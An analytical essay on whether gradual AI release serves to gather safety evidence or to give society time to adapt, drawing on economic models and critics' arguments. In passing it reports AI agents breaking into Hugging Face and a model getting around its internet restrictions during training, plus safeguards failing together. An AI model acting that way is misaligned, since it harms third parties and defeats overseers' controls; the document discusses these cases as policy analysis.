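In this example, people learn about harm because the developer releases the system. Economists who study how quickly society should adopt AI disagree about whether learning requires release, and their advice depends largely on what they assume about this.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns whether a new technology is safe only as time passes. Their model economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There may be a "disaster", meaning the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time that does not depend on how many sectors have switched, so each year without one makes society more confident that none is coming. When a disaster arrives, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage in proportion to how capable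 the technology is, and some of them cannot switch back.

Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if one is coming, and half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

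A faster-growing technology can take longer to spread because its potential damage grows along with its abilities. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay now loses relatively little of it. However, the delay comes late in the process. With the example's numbers, the paper's adoption rule has the first sector switching after about 9 years with the faster-growing technology and after about 18 with the slower one. The delay also depends on the assumption that a disaster would do more damage than the technology does good. When the damage is smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption.

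The exact dates deserve little weight, because Acemoglu and Lensman set the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and their example gives both technologies the same quality at the start, so nobody gains anything by switching at once. The model's reason for going slowly is more useful: people become surer over time whether a disaster is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman mention that a slower rollout might also leave time to write regulations, but nobody in the model becomes better prepared as the years pass. The model therefore supports slow release for the sake of evidence and doesn't address adaptation.

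Its convex path could even make adaptation harder. In the slower-growth case, about half of all sectors switch in the last eight years of a 43-year transition under the same rule. By then society is nearly certain that the technology is safe, so there is little reason to wait for more evidence. But displaced workers would be looking for new jobs at about the same time.

In Gans's model, by contrast, the chance of seeing harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. If this rule held in the worked example, a first stage of any size would be worth −11.9. A 5% pilot would have only a 5% chance of revealing the harm, and enlarging it would cause as much expected damage as it prevented. The pilot was worth +5.1 only because 5% of users were enough to reveal harm 90% of the time. That detection rate is plausible for an agent that often misreads account numbers, but much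 less so for a harm that requires many users, such as a flood of convincing rumours before an election.

The model's payoffs show how much depends on whether society can undo the first step. Let b be the benefit of full adoption in one period, D the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the chance that it is harmful, and δ the weight on the second period. If adoption is reversible, adopting fully in the first period is worth

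b − μD + δ(1 − μ)b.

The last term is there because society continues only if the technology proved safe. If adoption is irreversible, and society goes on to full adoption unless it sees harm, a first step of size x is worth

(x + δ)(b − μD) + δμx(1 − x)(D − b),

which is greatest at x = 1/2 + (b − μD) / (2δμ(D − b)), provided that this lies between 0 and 1. The solutions printed in the January 2024 draft differ a little and seem to contain algebra slips, but these formulas follow from its own payoffs.

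The next table gives both periods equal weight. It uses b = 10 and D = 210, so a harmful system still causes a net loss of 200.

| Chance of harm | Best first step if nobody can learn | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 48% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 5%, the first period brings a net loss on average, but society should still adopt the technology because of what it will learn. If it can withdraw later, it should adopt the technology fully at once. At 4%, the technology is worth adopting even without learning. The chance to learn makes no difference if adoption is reversible, but it is a reason to start smaller if adoption is permanent. At 10%, the possible loss is too great to justify even a small first step.

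Gans thinks laboratory evidence, which can be gathered without anyone adopting the technology, is most reliable when what is being tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with building materials or drugs. It is less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change how people treat one another once everyone uses it.

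The two goals conflict most directly when a harm is hard to assess without real use and institutions need a long time to prepare for it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain summary of Gans's work by Economic Policy, the journal that published it, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Institutions also need a long time to prepare for these. For example, if an AI tutor does pupils' homework very well, researchers may need whole schools to use it for a year or more to learn whether it weakens pupils' understanding. But schools need time to redesign homework and exams before most pupils have the tutor. A government would therefore hurry it into many schools if it cared only about evidence, but hold it back if it cared only about adaptation.

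The government could reduce the conflict by trying the change in some whole towns first. Every school in those towns would face the full change, so researchers could see effects that would never show up in a scattered 5% of pupils, while most of the country had time to prepare. But the pupils in the trial would bear the risk, and a harm that spreads nationally, such as employers losing trust in school grades, might still not appear.

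In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a 2024 Project Syndicate article for a general audience, Gans calls for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage. This is hard to reconcile with his model's all-or-nothing result for reversible adoption. It fits the irreversible case better, and he writes in the article that the unintended consequences of new technologies are often difficult to reverse.

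Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for learning from both waiting and use, which seems closest to the truth for AI. In their model, a large, short release and a small, long one may together reveal less than a large, long one. This matters for release plans because a harm that needs both many users and several years can appear only in the large, long release.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps how far the developer may scale up, then adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. In their model, the developer is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it bears less of the harm or because it gains more from success. It may also know more than the regulator. Of the policies they consider, this cap guarantees the best worst-case result, whatever the developer knows and however much it likes risk. If the developer goes slower than the cap,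 it does so to keep the option of stopping later, and society is no worse off. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), proposes a related policy that combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments.

The same kind of speed limit remains the best policy when time also lets people reduce the danger, though the regulator has to calculate it differently. One limit can therefore serve both goals, but a regulator that considered only evidence would probably set it at the wrong level.

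### Slowing down a technology known to be safe

Beraja and Zorzi leave safety out of their model. Everyone in it knows what automation will do, so there is nothing to learn from a pilot.

The reason to slow automation is again that displaced workers change jobs slowly and can't borrow enough in the meantime. Changing jobs can involve unemployment or retraining, and workers become less productive because some of their skills don't apply in the new job. Firms compare costs and profits using the market interest rate, so they automate too quickly and cut workers' incomes just when workers most need the money.

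In a version of the model fitted to the US economy, the government's best policy lengthens the half-life of the transition, the time it takes to get halfway, from 16 to 22 years. If the transition followed a simple exponential curve, it would then be 27% complete after ten years instead of 35%. The best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25, because there is no reason to slow automation once workers have moved.

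Workers whose jobs firms automate gain the equivalent of 0.80% of lifetime consumption from the policy, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. Overall welfare rises by a modest 0.20%.

A government could also help displaced workers with money. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements worth about $20,000 to the average displaced worker would help them as much as the tax does, but would cost far more in total than the United States budgets for its existing programme of this kind. This reason for slowing automation would disappear if workers could change jobs instantly or borrow freely. So delay may not be the best way to help people adapt, even when adaptation is a good reason for it.

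These transitions take so long that spacing out AI releases probably won't help much. The nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2 may be enough for researchers to study an AI model, but they are short compared with the six years that the best policy adds to the transition's half-life in this economic model. But employers take time to adopt an AI model after its release, so its effects on the labour market arrive gradually.

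Preparation can also reduce the need for evidence. Gans finds that when people learn from reversible use, spending on measures that limit harm lowers the value of learning about the harm. The worked example shows the same effect. Let H be the loss that a harmful system would cause on full release. Immediate release is worth 9 − 0.1H, and the 5% pilot is worth 8.1 − 0.015H. If preparation halves H from 200 to 100, the pilot is still much better, at 6.6 compared with −1. If preparation lets society absorb nearly all of the damage, cutting H to 10, immediate release is slightly better, at 8 compared with 7.95.

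Gans finds that the relationship changes under laboratory learning if adoption is irreversible. Measures that limit harm then make it worthwhile to adopt more of the technology early, while the laboratory is still looking for problems. A well-prepared society could reasonably take a bigger first step in that case too.

### Long internal use in secret

A developer can use a new model for its own work for a year without telling anyone. Employees are a narrow group of users, but records of their real work with the model are useful safety evidence.

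Keeping models secret for a year does almost nothing for adaptation, because nobody outside knows what to prepare for. It may even do harm by making the next public step larger. Suppose a developer builds four models in a year, each advancing a quarter of the way to a new level of capability, and disruption is again 6s², where s is now the jump in capability. Releasing each model in turn causes total disruption of 4 × 6 × (1/4)² = 1.5. If the developer releases only the last model, the public faces the whole jump at once and disruption is 6. The safety evidence could be equally good in both cases.

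The harm comes from the secrecy. If the developer announces the model on the first day of internal use and describes what it can do, the public gets a year's warning, and the year of internal use could serve both goals better than an early launch. The advice to build at full speed and slow only the broad release depends on this openness, because otherwise the gap between the developer's best model and the public's grows without the public knowing.

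After the break-in by OpenAI's agents, a company in Hugging Face's position has good reason to want to be told about such systems, even if the developer never plans to sell them.

A grid operator needs to know roughly what a model can do, how reliably, and when other people are likely to have something similar. It doesn't need the test questions or the details of unrepaired weaknesses, so a developer can keep those private. Details of a weakness help attackers, and published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which makes the tests less useful. Announcing what the model can do still has a drawback, because it shows rivals what is possible and may speed them up.

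The choice is harder when a developer has worrying but incomplete evidence about a powerful model. Caution about safety is a reason to keep the model inside the company. But if rivals are close behind, the public will soon encounter a similar capability anyway, and a wider release now might be the only way to make people take it seriously. A public demonstration, or access for a few regulators and defenders, would give much of the warning at less risk. If people ignore the warning, the developer still shouldn't release a model it believes may be dangerous just to get their attention, because some of them would lose more from the model than they gained from the warning.

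### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone gets notice and experience at once, and the developer gives up control over what happens next. A pilot is therefore useful only if it comes before publication. If someone leaks the weights during the 5% pilot in the worked example, and use spreads to everyone regardless of what the developer discovers, the plan is worth −12.9, the same as if nobody could detect the harm.

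That figure leaves out what other people might do with the discovery. If researchers find that a downloadable model is good at imitating bank customers' voices, the developer can't recall the model, but banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. Once the weights are public, safety evidence is useful mainly because the rest of society can learn from it what to prepare for.

Hosting a model also gives only limited evidence about whether its weights are safe to publish, because anyone who downloads the weights can avoid the filters and the staff who close abusive accounts. Even if the hosted model has run for a year without incident, the developer still has to test the version an attacker would use, with the safeguards removed and extra training for harmful tasks, before publishing the weights.

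Acemoglu and Lensman's model suggests how much adoption should slow when it is harder to reverse. In the slower-growth example, half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back after a disaster. If almost none of them could, the paper's adoption rule would delay the first adoption from about year 18 to year 25, and full adoption from about year 43 to year 53. A firm being unable to switch back is different from a model being impossible to recall, but the two are connected because a developer can force firms to stop using a harmful model it hosts, but not one they run themselves.

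Open weights help society adapt in some ways and make it harder in others. A hospital can run the same version for years and build its procedures around it, without worrying that the supplier will change or withdraw the model. Researchers without a contract with the developer can study the model and build defences. But once the weights are published, nobody can slow the model's spread if institutions fall behind. Offering the model only as a hosted service first gives institutions time to prepare, but how long this period should last depends on the aim. If testing the model takes a month and hospitals need a year to secure their systems, a developer that cares about both has to wait a year.

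Some preparations work only if people finish them before a capability spreads. Gans gives the example of forged historical records. To protect the real ones, a library could store copies with timestamps that nobody can alter, so that a later forgery would lack the right date. If the library starts after convincing forgeries are common, it can't be sure which documents to store. For threats like this, weeks of notice before a developer releases the weights help more than years of experience afterwards.

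### Choosing a release plan

A hosted model can also become hard to withdraw. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once secondary schools have adopted language models such as ChatGPT, it may be impossible to reverse this even if the models clearly harm learning. Successful adaptation can cause the same problem. If the banks in the earlier example have closed their call centres because the AI agent works well, switching it off will leave customers with nobody to call. If withdrawal causes the same disruption as release in the worked example, 6s², the disruption is 0.015 for ending a 5% pilot and 6 for ending a full release. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a system should therefore ask early customers to keep their old arrangements running, even though this slows their adjustment.

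Announcing the release schedule can also help society adapt while weakening the safety evidence. Banks and regulators can plan much better if they know that the agent will reach every bank in March, but a fraudster who knows the date can save a trick for the full launch that the pilot might otherwise have exposed. The developer could announce the earliest possible date for the wider release without disclosing exactly when the pilot will end.

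The choice of early users raises a similar problem. In what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, sectors with little potential for harm may use a technology freely, while others wait until it seems fairly safe. If evidence comes with time, even without use, making the other sectors wait sacrifices little knowledge. But if evidence comes from use, ten years of good results in advertising may be a poor guide to what will happen in hospitals. Someone would also need to run a small, closely watched trial in a hospital, and hospitals would need time to prepare for what comes after it.

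The rules for stopping differ most. To act on safety evidence, a developer needs to set a limit on faults before the release and should stop if the system exceeds it, however well prepared its customers are. To allow for adaptation, it needs a list of required preparations and should delay the next step if they are late, even if the system's record is perfect. The second rule also needs an end date or a test of progress. Otherwise an institution that never prepares could block a useful system forever, even after the reason for waiting has gone. The best automation tax similarly fades once workers have found new jobs.

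| Decision | To gather safety evidence | To give society time to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Choose people likely to expose faults, such as varied users, expert testers and paid attackers | Choose people who have to prepare, such as defenders, regulators, employers and schools, then widen access |
| Step size | Start small, but with enough users to bring out the fault; take larger steps after a good record | Take fairly even steps, none too large for institutions to absorb |
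| Spacing | Wait until enough cases have come in and someone has examined them | Wait long enough for institutions to make specific changes |
| Disclosure | Give assessors full results; keep some tests and unrepaired weaknesses private | Publish capabilities and likely dates well before release |
| Monitoring | Track faults and near misses, and estimate how many go unnoticed | Track patches installed, fraud losses, job losses and staff trained |
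| Reversibility | Keep the power to withdraw the system at once | Give notice before withdrawal, and allow extra time before any step that nobody can undo |
| Rule for stopping | Stop if faults exceed a limit set beforehand; resume after repair and new tests | Hold the next step if key preparations are late; resume when they are ready or when waiting no longer brings progress |

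## Do critics of gradual release confuse the two reasons?

The two goals call for different release plans, so an objection to one may not apply to the other. Even if a pilot would teach the developer nothing, for example, hospitals might still need the extra months to adapt. Critics seldom say which reason they are attacking, but the harm they describe usually makes it clear.

### Trial and error with agents

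David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its frontier launches. In October 2026 he explained in The Atlantic why he had left. He wrote that OpenAI relies on iterative deployment to find problems after release, and that this "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). The stakes of those failures grow with the technology's capabilities. He wants "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to an extract in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

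Some invented numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose each launch has a 10% chance of a serious failure, and each model can do twice as much damage as the one before. Over 12 launches, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. A failure at the twelfth launch would do 2,048 times the damage of a failure at the first, which is more than failures at all 11 earlier launches combined. To keep the expected damage per launch constant, the developer would have to cut the chance of failure to about 1 in 20,000 by the twelfth launch. Learning from release is an adequate answer to Robinson only if it reduces the chance of failure as fast as growing capability increases the damage. No launch record could confirm a failure rate that low, since by the rule of three this would take about 60,000 launches without a failure.

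Robinson criticises the safety-evidence reason, and only for recent systems. In the WBOI radio interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he says iterative deployment "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots", but that agents acting in the world need much more rigour. He also worries that machines will do so much of the work that people lose the satisfaction of a job well done, but he treats this as a separate subject, and the harm would come from systems that work as intended. He doesn't discuss whether spacing out releases helps institutions.

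His examples, which include the break-in at Hugging Face and a model's getting around its internet restrictions during training, fit his argument less well. Both happened before any public release, so delaying launches would not have prevented them. They are evidence against trial and error inside the laboratory. MIRI's objection that alignment methods may fail on systems people can't supervise does apply directly to learning from release.

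Robinson's alternative is to run AI companies like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one human error can't cause a disaster. If three safeguards each fail once in 30 attempts, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in 27,000. But if whatever defeats one also defeats the others, all three fail together once in 30. Zvi Mowshowitz had warned of this in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), arguing that the skills a model needs to get past one safeguard mostly get it past the rest. Nuclear engineers and airlines also learned much of what they know from accidents, as Tom's Hardware points out in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. AI companies can borrow these industries' methods, but nobody has a comparable accident record for AI agents.

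An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by WBOI, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". According to Ynet, OpenAI also says it will pause training or delay launches when necessary, and it had already acted on this by holding back its largest training run in August. But OpenAI can only keep its models within what it can manage if it knows the limit, and at Hugging Face it found out afterwards that its controls were too weak. A better reply would be that gradual release can be one of Robinson's layers of protection, as long as the developer doesn't rely on it to find faults it should already have found.

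### "Low stakes for whom?"

Robinson thinks learning from release was acceptable for chatbots. Matthew Raine's testimony to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025 is a reason to doubt even that. His 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Raine told the senators that the chatbot had encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has denied in court that ChatGPT caused the death. Raine also asked Altman "low stakes for whom?", because Altman had said in a talk that companies learn to make AI safe by releasing it and getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low.

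The question challenges the first premise of the safety-evidence rationale, that a limited release reveals failures while the harm is still small. Altman presumably meant small compared with what later systems could do. But for the family of someone who dies, the harm could hardly be greater. The release was also large, with about 500 million people using ChatGPT each week that spring. A fault that gravely harmed one in a million of those weekly users would have harmed 500 people a week.

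In OpenAI's defence, wide use revealed a weakness that a test made up of short exchanges would miss. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Still, it could have paid adults to hold conversations lasting weeks before it offered the product to teenagers. These tests would not have reproduced a real crisis, but they might well have shown the safeguards weakening.

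Raine's question does not undermine the adaptation rationale. With a slower rollout to teenagers, parents and schools might have learned how readily young people confide in a chatbot and what to watch for.

### Learning when to stop

In his reply to OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety and alignment, Mowshowitz quotes the sentence that gives both reasons. He accepts iterative deployment "at the current margins", with proper precautions, provided the developer also uses it "to figure out when to stop".

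His main objection to the safety evidence concerns what he calls phase changes, points at which a developer's precautions stop working or no longer match the new threats. He considers GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 plausible examples, and expects the most important ones to come later. A new capability could make a safety method fail and, at the same time, make that failure much more dangerous. He thinks a developer that waits for visible damage before reacting to rapid progress will react too late.

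Mowshowitz also defends the caution over GPT-2, as does Miles Brundage, who worked on that release at OpenAI. People now think the fears were silly because nothing terrible happened. Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI was testing whether the model was dangerous while the company could still turn it off. This is not quite right, because OpenAI could not recall the weights it had published and could only withhold the next size. Elsewhere he does distinguish between open and closed models, saying that a developer can responsibly move faster with a closed model because it has better options if something goes wrong.

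His objections to the adaptation rationale are different. He thinks OpenAI, though it expects enormous change, still assumes that people will keep their property, savings and place in the economy. If those assumptions fail, more notice may not help a bank or a court much. People could also gradually lose control without any misuse or obvious fault, by handing decisions over to AI systems because each handover is efficient. And he thinks ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off investment, which resembles Alexander's complaint that releases use up the time they are supposed to provide.

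So Mowshowitz criticizes both reasons without confusing them. OpenAI could reply that it agrees about stopping, and point to the training run it put on hold. They would still disagree about whether a developer would notice a phase change in time. In the earlier example of a 50-step attack, modest gains on single steps made the whole attack far more likely to succeed. A developer who tested only single steps could have missed the danger that tests of whole attacks would have revealed in advance. On adaptation, hospitals and banks can usefully prepare for ordinary disruption even if no preparation would be enough for the most extreme changes Mowshowitz describes.

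### One phrase with two meanings

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi does confuse the two reasons. In The Hill's *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (2023), he examines two remarks that Altman made at OpenAI's developers conference that year. Altman said that "gradual iterative deployment" is the best way to address AI's safety challenges. He also said it is important because people who start using AI agents early can learn "what the world is going to be like" once the agents improve.

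Altman's first remark is about safety, though he didn't explain how release would help. His second is about adaptation. Mizrahi asks how gradual release addresses safety problems, finds no answer in the second remark, and concludes that the phrase is "utterly empty as a safety measure". But Altman was answering a different question there. He is partly to blame, since he used the same phrase both times and introduced the second use with "As I mentioned before".

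Mizrahi then imagines a drug company that announces gradual iterative deployment of a drug with known safety problems, so that people can get a feel for a world with more effective drugs. The plan sounds absurd for two separate reasons. The company already knows about the problems, so selling the drug is a poor way to discover them. And a better drug seldom requires banks, schools or courts to change how they work, so society has little to get used to. An AI agent that handles bank calls may require all of those changes. The comparison is therefore effective against the claim about evidence but has little bearing on the claim about adaptation.

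Even if we consider only safety evidence, drug trials are a form of gradual release. Companies test a new drug on volunteers in several phases before it goes on general sale, and Mizrahi notes that researchers keep studying its safety in a larger population afterwards. He objects to the order of testing and release, and wants developers to establish safety in controlled experiments with informed volunteers before they release anything to the public. This is reasonable for known faults and for any fault that volunteers would encounter. It works less well for fraud, because people who commit fraud don't join experiments that would reveal their methods.

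### Accepting "some bad things"

In October 2026 Politico interviewed Altman for the first edition of Decoded. Asked how OpenAI differed from Anthropic, he said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and "people having the agency". *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman meant hacks, scams and misuse, and that he excluded the gravest dangers, such as people losing control of AI. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that lighter regulation means accepting some harm "as society figures out the resilience" (quoted in Common Dreams, *'Freaking Insane'*, 2026).

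Altman argues here from the benefits of AI, the value of letting many people use it, and society's ability to adapt. He does not claim that the harm will teach OpenAI how to make its models safer. Adaptation is normally a reason to go slowly, so that people are ready when a capability arrives, but Altman uses it as a reason to tolerate harm in the meantime. By saying that society is still working out its resilience, he concedes that people aren't ready yet.

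Many of the replies are about other kinds of harm. Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders asking Altman which bad things he meant and suggesting several.

| Sanders's suggestion | Likely source of the harm | Does Altman's remark cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of tens of millions of jobs | Systems that work as intended | It isn't among his examples |
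| A mass surveillance state | Misuse, perhaps by a government | Possibly, though he named hacks and scams |
| A mental health crisis among children | Faulty systems, or heavy use of ones that work | It isn't among his examples |
| A global financial crisis | Faults, misuse or disruption | Unclear |
| Mass extinction | Loss of control, or misuse on a huge scale | No, he said the world should not accept catastrophic risks |

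The list mixes very different things if it is meant to describe Altman's view, but it is fair as a question, because "some bad things" is vague and each item calls for a different response. Testing may help prevent a rogue agent, for example, but it won't save jobs from a system that works, which calls for measures such as retraining workers. Adam Carlson, a pollster quoted by Common Dreams, complained that Altman had not specified what he meant. Altman had done so in the interview, but Politico's post promoting it on X quoted only the sentence about bad things.

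The Cybernews editorial misreads the remark more seriously, taking it to mean that people should put up with rogue agents because AI will improve. It then imagines false cancer diagnoses, crashes and chatbots that send voters to the wrong polling station. Most of these are failures of the AI system. An argument that people should tolerate them while developers learn would be the safety-evidence rationale, which Altman wasn't using. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* makes a different mistake, taking his refusal to accept catastrophic risks as a sign that he doesn't believe in them.

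What Altman did say is open to better objections. He predicts that people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things*. If he means the number of good acts, he could be right and the harm could still outweigh the good. Suppose people do 1,000 helpful things with AI for every harmful one, and each helpful act is worth $10. A single harmful act that costs $50,000 would outweigh their combined value five times over. Hacks vary enormously in cost, so we learn very little from counting acts.

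Altman also contrasts wide access with a world in which a single laboratory holds the technology and shares out the benefits, which he calls "a completely unacceptable trade-off". He leaves out the options in between, including the restricted releases that both companies have used. Stanciuc reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the company's proposed rules would apply only to the most advanced models. And Altman supports tougher regulation in some areas, so he and his rival may disagree less than the interview suggested.

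### Consent

Suppose that during the pilot at the first bank, the agent reads a customer's balance out to a stranger. Even if the pilot produces excellent evidence and regulators use the time well, she could object that nobody asked for her consent. Neither reason for gradual release addresses that objection, because both are about benefits to other people.

The more lasting part of Mizrahi's article is its objection about consent. Patients in a drug trial give voluntary, informed consent, and he asks why AI companies may test their products on the public without it. Two of the replies to Altman make related points. Illinois governor JB Pritzker said Altman should not be the one deciding which bad things humanity has to accept. The technology company Proton wrote that Altman was happy to accept bad things "as long as they happen to you."

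Accepting a chatbot's terms of service is not the same as agreeing to take part in a test, though a developer may cite those terms as consent. Many of the people at risk also never use the product. A pensioner who loses money to a scammer using a cloned voice may never have opened an AI app, and Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation.

Asking everyone isn't feasible either. If each of 500 people independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 500 would agree is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Societies decide collectively to allow cars on the road, through laws that set speed limits and make drivers buy insurance, without asking every pedestrian. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI accepted that societies would need ways of "democratically deciding about these trade-offs". Pritzker's objection is strongest where the company makes such a decision instead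 of a public body.

Waiting also affects people who haven't agreed to it, such as patients who would have benefited from a new system. Their loss matters, but the objection still holds. Most people think exposing someone to a danger is worse than delaying a benefit, and a developer can often offer early access to the people who want it most.

Asking users for consent before testing a new version on them would change who is in the test. Volunteers may be unusually confident with technology or unusually careful, and people in a crisis may never sign up. An A/B test, like the one OpenAI ran on its sycophantic update, gives a fair comparison partly because users haven't chosen the new version.

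Consent fits better with adaptation, because both depend on notice. If the bank tells its customers about the agent a month ahead, they can ask to speak to a person and learn which requests to be suspicious of. The bank can also promise to refund losses, which makes the risk easier to accept. These measures would not help with a system that might escape human control. Opting out would not reduce a customer's danger, so only a collective decision could authorise that risk.

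### When refuting one reason is enough

Of the four critics who set out a full argument, only Mizrahi confuses the two reasons. Robinson and Raine dispute only the claim about safety evidence, while Mowshowitz disputes both reasons on separate grounds. The quick replies to Altman more often mix different kinds of harm, though Pritzker's and Proton's objections don't depend on either reason.

Whether criticism of one reason defeats the case for a release depends on what else supports the release. Suppose a developer compares a limited release with no release. It adds up the direct benefits to users, the value of the evidence and the value of the preparation that the release makes possible, then subtracts the expected harm. The figures below are invented.

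| Limited release | Benefits to users | Evidence | Adaptation | Expected harm | Total | Total if the evidence claim fails | Total if the adaptation claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank agent at one bank | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | +2 | −3 | +1 |
| AI tutor in a few towns | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| Minor chatbot upgrade | 9 | 1 | 1 | 4 | +7 | +6 | +6 |

A critic can refute the case for the bank pilot by showing that the developer would learn nothing from it, and the case for the tutor trial by showing that schools would not use the time to adapt. Even if both reasons failed, the chatbot upgrade would still be worth +5, because its benefits to users are enough on their own. A critic of the upgrade has to show that the harm is greater than the developer thinks, or that the developer has no right to impose it.

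When the possible harm is a permanent loss of control, preparation outside the company can't offset much of it, so the release depends almost entirely on the evidence that the system is safe. If Robinson is right that developers can't learn safely from failures of this kind, he can reject such a release without addressing adaptation, unless the developer can show beforehand that the system is safe.

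Refuting a reason for gradual release can also support the case for faster release. If releasing in stages taught developers nothing and nobody used the time to prepare, a company with a harmless product might as well release it to everyone at once. Mizrahi's criticism supports holding a product back only when combined with his further claim that the burden of proof lies with the company.

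## Do developers gain from leaving the two reasons unseparated?

When a critic refutes one reason for gradual release, the developer may fall back on the other. Suppose the developer of the bank agent says that starting at one bank will reveal the agent's faults. A critic shows that one bank has too few callers for that, and the developer replies that the slow start is mainly to give other banks time to prepare. The critic then finds that the other banks haven't prepared, and the developer replies that the aim is to learn. Each reply could be sincere, but the developer has never agreed to stop if it learns nothing or to wait if the banks aren't ready.

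A developer that behaves like this is exploiting the ambiguity between the two reasons. When someone challenges one reason for a release, the developer cites the other, without accepting the limits that either would impose.

To illustrate the possible gain, suppose a developer plans 100 release steps. It has enough safety evidence for 70 of them, institutions are ready for 50, and the two conditions are independent. A developer that requires both conditions takes 35 steps. One that requires only safety evidence takes 70. One that justifies each step by whichever condition holds takes 85, skipping only the 15 where both fail.

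A sincere developer may also give both reasons, so hearing both proves little. Three tests are more informative.

1. Does the developer's reason shift with the objection?
2. Has the developer published a condition for delaying a release because society is unprepared?
3. On what ground has the developer held releases back?

OpenAI is the natural company to test, because it has explained its release policy in public since 2019.

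### What OpenAI has said release is for

In the 2019 report on GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues explained the nine-month delay mainly as time to analyse risks and benefits, so that findings from the smaller models could guide decisions about the larger ones. Adaptation was a secondary reason. They hoped that researchers would have a chance to reduce misuse and that the public would learn to trust what it reads a little less.

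OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) gave more space to adaptation. It argued that a gradual transition lets people and institutions understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI also wanted to learn quickly from real use, and it combined the two reasons when it wrote that "we have to continuously learn and adapt" by deploying less powerful versions of the technology. That sentence is about safety evidence if "we" means OpenAI, but it is also about adaptation if "we" means everybody.

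Later that year, OpenAI (2023) wrote in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, that iterative deployment had improved its safety infrastructure. The commentary *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* quotes another remark from the company, that "we cannot simply do less" and must keep learning through iterative deployment. In that remark, OpenAI uses the need for evidence as an argument against restraint.

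In a comment to a US government agency on publishing model weights, OpenAI (2024) described iterative deployment as a way to improve people's lives and help society adjust. It then discussed how little a laboratory can predict about how people will use and abuse its models. The comment was also unusually specific about adaptation. If a model poses severe risks to public safety, OpenAI wrote, its developer may need to warn infrastructure providers or limit access before wide release, to create "both time and motivation" for building defences.

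OpenAI gave both reasons in a single sentence of its 2025 statement. Elsewhere in the statement, it described society's adjustment and the feedback on risks as two results of the same process, but it gave no rule for choosing between them when they conflict.

Altman separated the reasons more clearly in April 2026. He placed iterative deployment under a principle called "Resilience" and explained it by society's need for time. He added that it was not meant as OpenAI's "only safety strategy", since the company must also build safe systems and work on technical alignment. He placed learning from deployment under another principle, "Adaptability", which refers to OpenAI's willingness to change its mind and not to society's adaptation. But he still uses the same or nearly the same name for the policy under both principles.

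| Statement | Safety evidence | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 report, 2019 | Main use of the delay | A hoped-for benefit |
| *Planning for AGI and beyond*, 2023 | Fast feedback from use | Main argument for a gradual transition |
| Comment on open weights, 2024 | Needed because laboratories can't predict all uses | Part of the definition of iterative deployment |
| Safety statement, 2025 | First purpose in the list | Second purpose in the list |
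| *Our principles*, 2026 | Under "Adaptability" | Under "Resilience" |

OpenAI gave both reasons from the start, though its emphasis changed over time. It did not invent the adaptation rationale to defend its policy after the safety-evidence rationale ran into problems.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI has changed its explanation of why it held GPT-2 back more than its explanation of what release is for. In 2019 it said it feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. In 2024 it described the staged release as a successful experiment, because seeing no significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full model. In 2025 it attributed the delay to its former belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

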